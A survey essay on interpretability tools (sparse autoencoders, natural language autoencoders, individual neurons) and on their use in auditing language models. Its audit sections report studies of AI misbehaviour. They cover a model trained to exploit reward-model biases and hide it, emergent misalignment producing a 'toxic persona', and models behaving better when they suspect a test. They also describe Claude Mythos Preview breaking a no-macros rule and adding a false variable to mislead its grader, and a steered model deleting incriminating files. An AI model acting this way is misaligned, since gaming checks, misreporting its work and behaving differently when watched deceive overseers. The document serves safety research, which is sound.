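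Among the selected latents, the coefficient fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. So a readable dictionary doesn't guarantee good steering. This fits Chanin's finding that auto-interpretability scores stay the same when the directions used for steering are scrambled. But the study compares whole autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether the more readable latents within one autoencoder steer better than the others.

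Two later papers look for other ways to predict which latents will steer well. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour are often not the best for producing it. It suggests adding related latents, since a concept may be split across several. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, show that the positions of a latent's neighbours in the dictionary partly predict how strongly it must be steered. The prediction needs no trial runs, but it is weaker in deep layers, where steering often required more strength than the researchers had allowed for.

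### Do supervised methods have an unfair advantage?

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can object that AxBench compared a plain autoencoder, which got no labelled examples, with difference in means and linear probes, which learn from them. Giving that autoencoder the labels brought its detection close to that of the best methods but did not change how well it steered. In the other two studies, the sparse probes learned from the same labelled examples as the methods they were compared with and still did no better.

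Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that labels can also help with steering if researchers use them differently. They took posts from question-and-answer forums, where users add tags such as "baseball", and looked for latents that were active on much of the text in posts with a given tag but rarely in other posts. They kept the 50 best matches that also passed a low threshold on Arad and colleagues' output score. On AxBench's measure, the latents they found for several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in the original study, but not as well as prompts.

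Dropping the output score made little difference, so latents that match human tags often affect the output in the expected way. This is better evidence for the latents than automatic labels provided. But the method looks for concepts that the dictionary already represents well, while LoRA's score in AxBench covers concepts that were not chosen this way. Jørgensen and Hansen call their work a partial rebuttal and describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful for research than for products.

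Labels are also cheap when the concept is known. Wu and colleagues paid less than 0.006 cents per generated example, so 144 cost less than a cent. Prompts need no examples, but they work only because developers have trained the model to follow instructions. The need for labels is a much stronger objection when nobody knows which concept to look for, because supervised methods can't start without one, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. None of these comparisons tests how well sparse autoencoders help people find such a concept.

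## Sparse autoencoders in audits of language models

An auditor of a language model may have to look for a fault that nobody suspects. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders should be used for this kind of discovery. Simpler methods beat them at detection and steering, where the researcher specifies the concept in advance ("does this text mention dogs?"). In discovery, the researcher has to find the concept, and a sparse autoencoder's dictionary provides a long but finite list to search. The concept may be quite ordinary. For example, researchers know what surprise is but may not know that it predicts which headlines people click on.

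One of their two main examples is an earlier study led by Movva. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of texts such as headlines, kept the latents that best predicted an outcome such as clicks, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis about what attracts readers. The method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than prompting a language model or using older topic-finding methods did, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

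In the other example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with a line ending in "starving rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model had picked its rhyme before starting the second.

An unreliable latent does less damage in discovery than in detection. If a latent leads researchers to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can label the headlines for protests directly. This check would give the right answer even if the latent missed half the protests. But the check can't reveal a concept for which the dictionary has no latent, like the London boroughs missing from Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary.

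In a comment on Google DeepMind's negative results, Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, said that perhaps 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value lies in finding problems nobody anticipated. He sees more value in cases where people know the concept but have no data that isolates it. His example is a classifier that relies on gender when it guesses people's professions from short biographies. Marks and his colleagues had used sparse autoencoders to remove the gender signal without labelled examples of gender. He grants that deleting gendered words also works well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

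### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams to work out what was wrong with it. Several teams succeeded, which Amodei cited as a sign of progress.

The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, a program that rates a language model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the training worked in a version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Training began with invented documents about a non-existent Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. For example, they score recipes higher for including chocolate and answers lower for advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to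 hide that it was doing so. An auditor who notices the chocolate in the model's recipes has found a symptom of the underlying fault, which is that the model knowingly exploits errors in the program that scores it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier successes at this task depended crucially on access to the training data. Those data included the invented documents, so an auditor could look for them with semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning. Marks later listed semantic search in this audit among the simple methods that had done well on tasks where sparse autoencoders had seemed to perform best. He mainly takes the result to mean that training data are easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised, and that fewer problems need interpretability.

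A follow-up study led by Bricken gave the audit to AI agents. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the invented documents. The first autoencoder may therefore have worked partly as a complicated way to search for the incriminating documents. With a real fault, there might be no such documents to find, for instance if a model pieced together a goal from many texts that never state it.

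### A latent for a toxic character

In emergent misalignment, a narrow fault in training spreads to a model's general behaviour. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a small set of examples) on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure programs, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI got the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when they asked it for quick ways to make money.

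To find out what had changed, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer. They then ran the original model and the fine-tuned one on 44 prompts that tend to draw out malicious answers, and computed how much each latent's average activation had risen:

$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{fine-tuned}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{original}}$$

The researchers took the 1,000 latents with the largest rises in activation and steered the original GPT-4o with each one. Ten stood out for producing malicious answers while keeping incoherent answers to 10 per cent or less. The strongest, named "toxic persona", responds mostly to the speech of morally dubious characters. Several of the others concern sarcasm. Adding the "toxic persona" direction made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their malicious answers.

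Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. In their account, playing a bad character makes bad car advice more likely, so fine-tuning on such advice strengthens that character, along with the rest of its behaviour. Models that write out their reasoning provided some independent support. After the team rewarded them for incorrect answers, their reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona.

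Steering in both directions is good evidence that the toxic direction affects the behaviour. The team also reports that the rise in this latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others it examined, but the researchers had ranked the latents by their average rise in nine of the misaligned models, which makes the separation less impressive. A more informative experiment mixed good and bad examples. Malicious answers appeared once bad examples made up 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code, but the latent's activation had already risen substantially at 5 per cent, when the ordinary test still found no malicious answers.

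By then, the researchers knew which latent to watch because they had found it with prompts that revealed a known problem. To see how far they could get without those prompts, they ranked the latents again by how much each had risen on the fine-tuning data alone. The toxic latent and three sarcastic ones were among the top 100, a list short enough for a person to read. But the team still needed a test for malicious answers to show which latents caused them. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the new character was likely to be one of the largest changes in the model; a full training run changes much more.

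The researchers say they made progress faster with the sparse autoencoder than with simpler methods, though they don't measure the difference. Subtracting one model's average activations from the other's would also have given a direction for steering, but the autoencoder split the change into parts with readable labels, which led the researchers to think of characters.

### Claude and the suspicion of being tested

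Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic similarly compared the final model with an early version from the later stages of training, using scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the document that reports the company's tests of the model, describes what the company believed was the first pre-release audit of a frontier model's internals. In two of the four sets of scenarios, the latent whose activation rose most between the two versions responds to fake or suspicious content. Activation also rose in latents for fiction, machine-generated text and AI safety. The final model apparently recognised the scenarios as artificial more strongly than the early version did.

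In one set, the researchers measured activations on the prompts alone, before the model had written anything, so the latents in that set could not have been reacting to the model's own remarks about being tested. Choosing the important latents still took judgement, because the same top ten included latents for word fragments, colons in data files and JavaScript code. Claude had been saying more and more often that it was being tested, which gave the researchers a reason to pick the latents about fakery. The dictionary supported a suspicion that they could have formed by reading the answers.

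The researchers then tested whether the suspicion affected Claude's behaviour by steering the model away from 14 directions. Ten were latents, and the other four came from subtracting activations for pairs of prompts, such as one that calls a scenario fictional and one that calls it real.

| Scenarios | Claude said it was a test | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
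|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic temptations (100) | over 80% | 0 | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50) | 100% | 0 | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | – |

For the synthetic temptations, the researchers also steered with ten random latents at the same strength as the chosen ones. None of these led to a misaligned action, so a strong disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect. Anthropic concludes that Claude's good behaviour in tests depends partly on recognising that it is being tested, but that this accounts for only part of the improvement over earlier models.

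Other explanations are possible. A direction might mix awareness of tests with a tendency to behave well, although nothing in the latents' examples suggests this. Steering might also damage the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual even for misaligned answers. The direction in that example came from a pair of prompts, so the researchers no longer needed a dictionary to act on the concept once they knew it. This is consistent with Peng and Movva's argument.

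Sparse autoencoders remained in use in 2026. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists their latents among the "practical tools for investigating model behavior" that Anthropic had tried. The company again suppressed the model's signs of test awareness. According to a passage the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse. But Anthropic was unsure what would happen in ordinary use, because suspecting a test may be part of how Claude recognises misuse.

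In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described an assessment that used latents for routine monitoring. An automated system chose latents for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), and used them to check samples of transcripts during training (see the notes in *Section 4b*). Anthropic used the procedure again for Claude Opus 4.7. Unlike discovery, this kind of monitoring requires somebody to list the concepts in advance. A linear probe might do it as well or better, though one dictionary can cover many concepts at once.

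The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 scores test awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge then rates it from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means that the model's internal state shows awareness and that the awareness shapes a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. The steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 were flawed, but they were an attempt to measure this effect.

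Anthropic's interpretability team was also still developing the method in June, when its *Circuits Updates* (2026) called sparse autoencoders a "valuable tool" and presented a new version, the turn-averaged sparse autoencoder.

### Autoencoders that write in words

A latent still needs a label, and somebody has to decide which of the active latents matter. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concedes, the outputs of sparse autoencoders "don't speak for themselves". A natural language autoencoder replaces the list of latents with a short text. One language model, the verbaliser, reads an activation vector $h$ and writes a description $z$. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector:

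$$h \;\rightarrow\; z \;\rightarrow\; \hat h, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2$$

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both begin as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced $h$. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and teaches the reconstructor to reconstruct $h$ from those descriptions.

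This loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained them on summaries of texts written by Claude Opus 4.5, and added a penalty that helps keep the descriptions readable. Explained variance then rose from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8. To test for a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

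The method's best discovery came from an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case where it answered in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Auditors hope to find unknown faults like this one, and the training examples are evidence of it whether or not the descriptions are accurate.

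In other cases the descriptions were harder to confirm. In one task, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added the variable "No_macro_used=True". According to the descriptions, this was a trick to mislead whoever graded the work. The macro and the false variable are visible in the program, but the motive appears only in the descriptions.

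The researchers can test some claims by editing the text. For the couplet about the carrot, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description, along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered Opus 4.6 with the difference $\Delta$ between the two results:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense. Promoting the word "mouse" directly might have had a similar effect. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 was supposed to give an odd number, but its instructions included the information that even numbers earned a reward, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd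 answers much more common, although the edit contained no number. However, the original behaviour is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

They also looked for unspoken awareness of tests. For each transcript, they took descriptions at 50 random places in the model's response and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description referred to a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions met this standard, and both were conversations about designing tests. In ten of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of transcripts met it, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test aloud. More realistic prompts tended to lower the percentage. Steering the model towards awareness raised it, and steering the model away lowered it.

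These checks support comparisons between tests, but the percentages themselves mean little. If each description had a 0.1 per cent chance of mentioning a test by mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in 50 would be $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or about 5 per cent. The method can also miss awareness. In a blackmail scenario, the descriptions mentioned a test less often than Claude said it was in one, partly because the 50 places rarely fell near the remark.

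Descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. One quoted a nonexistent introduction to the couplet. Claims about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring words. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. Readers can check these claims against the text, but they can't check claims about what the model was thinking in the same way. The verbaliser is a large language model, so it might infer a likely thought from the context and report it as if it were in the vector. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, its fluent prose makes an explanation more plausible without making it more faithful. A sparse autoencoder does a simple calculation, which leaves less room for this kind of error.

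Sparse autoencoders also take less compute, which makes them more practical for routine monitoring. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every vector, so running it on every word is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues directly compared the two kinds of autoencoder on the model with the hidden objective. They trained both on general text without the invented documents, then had agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit the model. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could identify the fault without any training data. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any condition. It had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

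The natural language autoencoder had an advantage in this test because its verbaliser began as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already held some knowledge of the invented study. This is a fair use of the method, since an auditor inside the company could also make such a copy, but the text may come as much from the verbaliser's existing knowledge as from the vector. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. When agents could search the text from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, they often looked up "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder gave them no further benefit.

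## Were single neurons readable after all?

An auditor who uses an autoencoder studies a second network in place of the original, because researchers had concluded that the original's own units (neurons) were too muddled to read. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this conclusion was mostly wrong. He had helped establish it by co-authoring *Zoom In* and starting OpenAI's project to label units automatically. He calls his new view a working hypothesis.

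Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability and so has a commercial interest in networks being readable. The company was not always on this side, though. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Goodfire's chief executive discusses sparse autoencoders as a breakthrough against superposition.

### Why researchers gave up on single units

The most famous unreadable unit is number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, which Olah and colleagues found responds to both cats and cars. The explainer *what are polysemantic neurons* reports that researchers tested whether such units detect something cats and cars share, such as sleekness, and found only cats and cars among the images that excited them. A sleekness detector should also respond to snakes and ferrets.

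The other famous case was the car detector in layer 4c, whose signal seemed to spread over several dog units in the next layer. Olah and colleagues took this to be superposition. Dogs and cars rarely appear together, so the network could store the car signal in the dog units, and later units could recover it from the combination of active units. If networks do this routinely, studying one unit at a time won't work, which is why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders.

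However, superposition is only one possible reason for a unit to have several apparent meanings. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a network that multiplies two numbers, which it can do with the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$$

Some units help to approximate the first square and others the second. A unit that tracks $x+y$ is active when either number is large, so it seems to have two unrelated meanings, although the network stores only two features in two dimensions. A comment on the post adds that a unit may track a single concept the researcher doesn't know. Someone who had never heard of entropy might find that a unit tracking it responds to heat and to mixing gases, and call the unit polysemantic.

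The choice of examples can also mislead. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in the language model BERT, where the apparent meaning of a unit changed with the dataset they took examples from. Suppose a unit responds to confident statements. Its strongest examples might all be about victories in a collection of sports reports, and all be verdicts in a collection of legal texts. Someone who saw only one of these sets could wrongly conclude that the unit detects victories, or that it detects verdicts. This is one reason later researchers, including those working on sparse autoencoders, sampled examples from the whole range of activations.

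Automated labels made the units look even less readable. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each unit in a GPT-2 model, then tried to simulate the unit's activations from it. According to OpenAI's announcement, the team released explanations for all 307,200 units, and GPT-4's were worse than those written by people. Only 5,203 explanations, or 1.7 per cent, captured more than half of the variance in a unit's activations.

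*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) then tested whether a unit was active on all texts about the concept in its label and on no others, and whether changing the unit's activation affected how the model handled that concept. Even the labels that GPT-4 was most confident about had high error rates, and the units had little or no causal effect of the expected kind.

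A neuron can get a bad label because it is hard to interpret or because the program that wrote the label described it poorly. When Bricken and colleagues found later in 2023 that sparse autoencoder latents were far more readable than neurons, most researchers attributed the bad labels to the neurons.

### Cats, cars and V shapes

Cammarata now blames the tools, along with a few design faults in InceptionV1. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press report on the essay, describes how his team re-examined the cat-and-car unit. They adjusted feature visualisation so that the search followed the paths through the network that real photographs activate. They also looked at what inhibits the unit most, not only what excites it.

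On the new reading, unit 4e:55 detects V shapes. Fox faces, flames, the pointed fronts of cars and jets of water from a fireboat excite it, while round things such as balls and wheels inhibit it. Whiskers and fur appeared in the older pictures because ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that the search tended to produce their features. The foxes and fireboats are the kind of evidence that the sleekness test required but did not produce.

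The dog units seem to detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, which would include cars seen from the front as well as dogs. Cammarata adds that no later unit recovers the car from the supposed combination, which undermines the idea that the car was stored there. He never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

That last point is a weakness in the original case, which rested heavily on a single circuit. The new labels need testing too, because "V shape" fits many photographs. A simple test would be to show the network drawn V shapes of different widths, like the drawn curves that supported the case for the curve detectors. The press report says the team traced gradients through the car circuit and disabled parts of it, which is better evidence than the pictures alone.

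Cammarata's general explanation for odd combinations is "recursive generalization", in which a unit comes to respond during training to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One unit in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In an example from the press report, a unit for rapeseed flowers comes to respond to yellow things, round things and dogs in fields of flowers, and eventually to broccoli.

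Watching this happen during training, as Cammarata says he has done, is good evidence for a particular unit. But such an explanation is too easy to produce after the fact, because almost any two things can be linked by a few associations. Someone who accepts every chain will never conclude that a unit is arbitrary. Even if the chain is real and makes the unit less mysterious, a person who reads the unit as "yellow flowers" will still be wrong about broccoli.

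### A repaired InceptionV1

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. He had found almost no readable units in the original network's last layer, but he judges 99 to 100 per cent of those in the improved version easy to read. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly readable. A small network might have one unit for cars, while a large one has separate units for many kinds of car.

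This fits poorly with the experiments on predicting units. Zimmermann and colleagues' automatic score ranked the original InceptionV1 first, and people did slightly worse on ConvNeXt, which the press report names as one of Cammarata's successes. Both results could be right, because those tests covered units from the whole network and used photographs or older pictures. But the 99 per cent figure comes from researchers who judged their own explanations, while Zimmermann and colleagues measured whether other people could predict how units behave.

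According to the press report, Cammarata also tried to force superposition by cutting layer 3b from 480 units to 10 and training the network from scratch. If a network combines unrelated features when it has too few units, these ten should have been hard to read. Instead, each was readable but broader than before, and a single "curve and ring" unit had replaced ten curve detectors for different angles.

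The result counts against the idea that a shortage of units is enough to cause superposition, but it is weaker evidence about rare features. Sharing units works only when features seldom occur together, and edges and curves occur throughout most photographs. Superposition would make more sense for rare concepts in a language model.

### The missing curve detectors

The best evidence in InceptionV1 against Cammarata comes from the same layer, 3b. For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and tested the latents on drawn curves, as Cammarata and colleagues had done with the units. Some latents matched the known curve detectors, while others filled gaps in the family by responding to curves at angles for which the layer has no unit.

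These additional detectors need not involve superposition. A curve whose angle lies between the preferred angles of two neighbouring units partly activates both, and an autoencoder with enough latents can assign a latent to that combination. Someone who knows what the two units detect could already work out the angle from their activations.

Unit 359 is harder to explain away, because it responds to curves at two very different angles. Gorton's autoencoder split it mainly into two latents for single curves and one for double curves. When Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, the double-curve latent weakened and the other two strengthened, which suggested that the double-curve latent was a flaw in the autoencoder. But autoencoders can also split a concept more finely than the network does, so the result doesn't prove that later layers treat the two curves separately. The weights leading out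 of unit 359 would be better evidence.

Gorton also found separate latents for two features that a single unit had combined, boundaries in general and boundaries with fur on one side. In Cammarata's comparison, according to the press report, latents instead responded to a range of inputs several times broader than the original units did. Neither finding shows which result is typical. Gorton calls the paper "a very early report" and presents examples without a systematic count.

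### Nine out of ten poles

Most current work on sparse autoencoders concerns language models, so the claims about those matter more. Each layer of a typical language model contains a block of units called an MLP. In recent models, these units are gated, which means that each one computes two weighted sums of its input, $g$ and $u$, and multiplies them after passing $g$ through a smooth relative of ReLU:

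$$a = \text{SiLU}(g)\cdot u, \qquad \text{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

If $g$ is 3 and $u$ is 2, the activation $a$ is about 5.7. If $u$ is −2, $a$ is about −5.7. The unit then adds $a$ times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so strongly positive and strongly negative activations push the model in opposite directions. A neuron pole is one of the two signs of a unit's activation.

In preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. Each unit has two poles, one for each sign, so a typical unit still has two jobs. If a unit's poles were independent, both would have one main job in only about 81 per cent of units ($0.9^2$).

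This 90 per cent is not directly comparable with the 1.7 per cent from 2023. To count towards the older figure, a unit in a much older model needed a short text that accounted for more than half the variance in its activations. The new figure is based on a judgement about how many jobs a pole has, and Cammarata says that it changes with the threshold for weak activations and with what counts as one job. For example, a unit for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and auditors might disagree about whether these are the same job. His automated tool had also listed unrelated jobs for this unit, but many of them turned out to be cases where "boat" was the next word. He included the number because early readers had asked for one, and he regards it as a rough guide.

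### Switching off nine tenths of the activity

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many groups of units, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. For every token, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 activations in the selected experts and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent.

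Strong activations are much easier to read than weak ones. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that units in Gemma 3 4B were about as readable as learned features when judged only by their strongest activations, but clearly less readable when judged by samples from the whole range. If models hardly use the weak activations, it matters little that they are hard to read.

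This may not extend far to other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the test left untouched the shared expert, which is active on every token. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active units. When inneratom-ai ranked all the units together, 12 per cent were enough to keep the rise in error to 2.9 per cent. That is still a small share, but results varied across 23 open models, and those without experts needed more of their units. In the Gemma 3 family, the share was 37.9 per cent for the smallest model and 21.5 per cent for the largest.

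As models grow, the share of units needed falls but the number rises, because larger models have so many more units in total. Gemma 3 needs about 14,000 active units per token at its smallest size and 286,000 at its largest. Even if every unit had a perfect label, nobody could read a 286,000-entry explanation of a single word. This is close to Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection that an accurate explanation of a large model is too long for a person to hold in mind.

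A router can also make units look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the units looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the text beforehand. inneratom-ai has not repeated this on the model that Tigges and colleagues tested and doesn't assume the result would be the same.

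### What 95 per cent accuracy means

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on the units and write a description of each. Another model then used each description to predict whether the unit would fire in a given passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternatives were random texts.

Random texts are easy to reject even with an imprecise description. If a unit responds to Colorado, the description "the American West" will do almost as well as "Colorado", because few random passages are about other western states. The tests on image networks that used only extreme activations had the same weakness. A harder comparison would use passages about neighbouring states, or passages that contain the right words in another sense, as Bricken and colleagues did for latents. EleutherAI, a research group that has tested labels for latents, also says that judging whole passages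 is easier than predicting activations token by token.

The accuracy would mean even less for a rare unit. Suppose one passage in 1,000 activates the unit, and the judge misclassifies 5 per cent of the passages that activate it and 5 per cent of those that don't. Of 100,000 passages, 100 activate the unit. The judge finds 95 of them but also wrongly selects 4,995 of the others, so only about 2 per cent of the passages it selects would activate the unit.

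Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that detect particular two-word phrases, testing 1,500 phrases. On average, the best unit for a phrase separated texts with the phrase from texts without it at an AUROC of 0.988. But in the text that activated each chosen unit most, the unit was almost never firing on the phrase. Learned features fired on the right phrase 75.6 per cent of the time.

Tigges and colleagues also ran more demanding tests. They disabled a unit and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted, token by token, from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. A vague description would be unlikely to achieve this, because the values have to be roughly right in the right places. The agents could also write texts that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion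 tokens. This confirms that they had found something that drives the units, although the strongest possible input reveals little about ordinary inputs, as Geirhos and colleagues showed for images. Tigges and colleagues accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) questions which texts the results came from. It calls for tests on gibberish, on new patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt, and on attempts to get round the model's safeguards. The BERT illusion is a good reason to ask about the texts. A description that works on ordinary web pages may fail on the inputs that worry an auditor.

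### Units in circuits

Other groups had reached related conclusions before Cammarata's essay appeared. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that makes Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, as in "The parents are" rather than "The parents is". To test a set $C$, they fixed everything outside it at its average activation and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right form:

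$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the scores of the right and wrong forms. It has one value for the chosen set, one for the full model $M$, and one with everything fixed. If these values were 3.8, 4 and 0, the faithfulness would be 0.95.

About 200 units brought the score close to 1, and roughly the same number of latents was needed. Earlier comparisons had made units look much worse, partly because they used the MLP's output, which sums the contributions of all the units. Looking at the units before they were summed made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for estimating each unit's importance closed the rest of the gap. However, the sentences came from simple templates, and the 200 units control only one verb, whereas a model needs 286,000 to predict any word at all.

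Shabalin and Piotrowski found that learned dictionaries often reproduce individual MLP neurons. They searched 13 public transcoders for features that read from and write to almost the same directions as a single neuron. In later layers, such features account for around half of all activity. This is a little less surprising given that a transcoder is trained to imitate the MLP, and copying its neurons is a natural way to do that.

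Their counts don't fully support their further claim that only these copies reappear when training starts from a different seed. In a dictionary of 32,000 features, 7,600 of the 9,800 that reappeared were copies of units. In a dictionary of a million, 10,500 of 22,000 were, so more than half of the features that reappeared were not copies.

A unit that seems muddled may be easier to interpret by what it adds to the output than by what activates it. In Llama 3.1 8B, one unit is active both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, explain that it promotes the name "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper. They found that units added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, someone who used this unit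 to find texts about the Bible would also get texts about passwords, so a unit with an easily understood effect can still be a poor detector.

A network may also represent a concept with a group of units. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) recovers such groups without labels and finds that they match sparse autoencoders on readability tests and work better for steering. The same units appear in many groups, where they combine to express narrower concepts. If so, a correct label for one unit describes only part of a concept.

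Researchers still need to interpret the residual stream, where Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet. It has far fewer dimensions than a model has units, and every layer shares them. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) gives this as one reason to expect something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the units.

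Units need no extra training, which is a clear practical advantage. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose units based on their descriptions and effects, and used them to detect harmful text and steer open models. The units steered about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find behaviour that researchers had hidden in a model. They detected harmful text better than keyword search, but they usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, as sparse autoencoders had.
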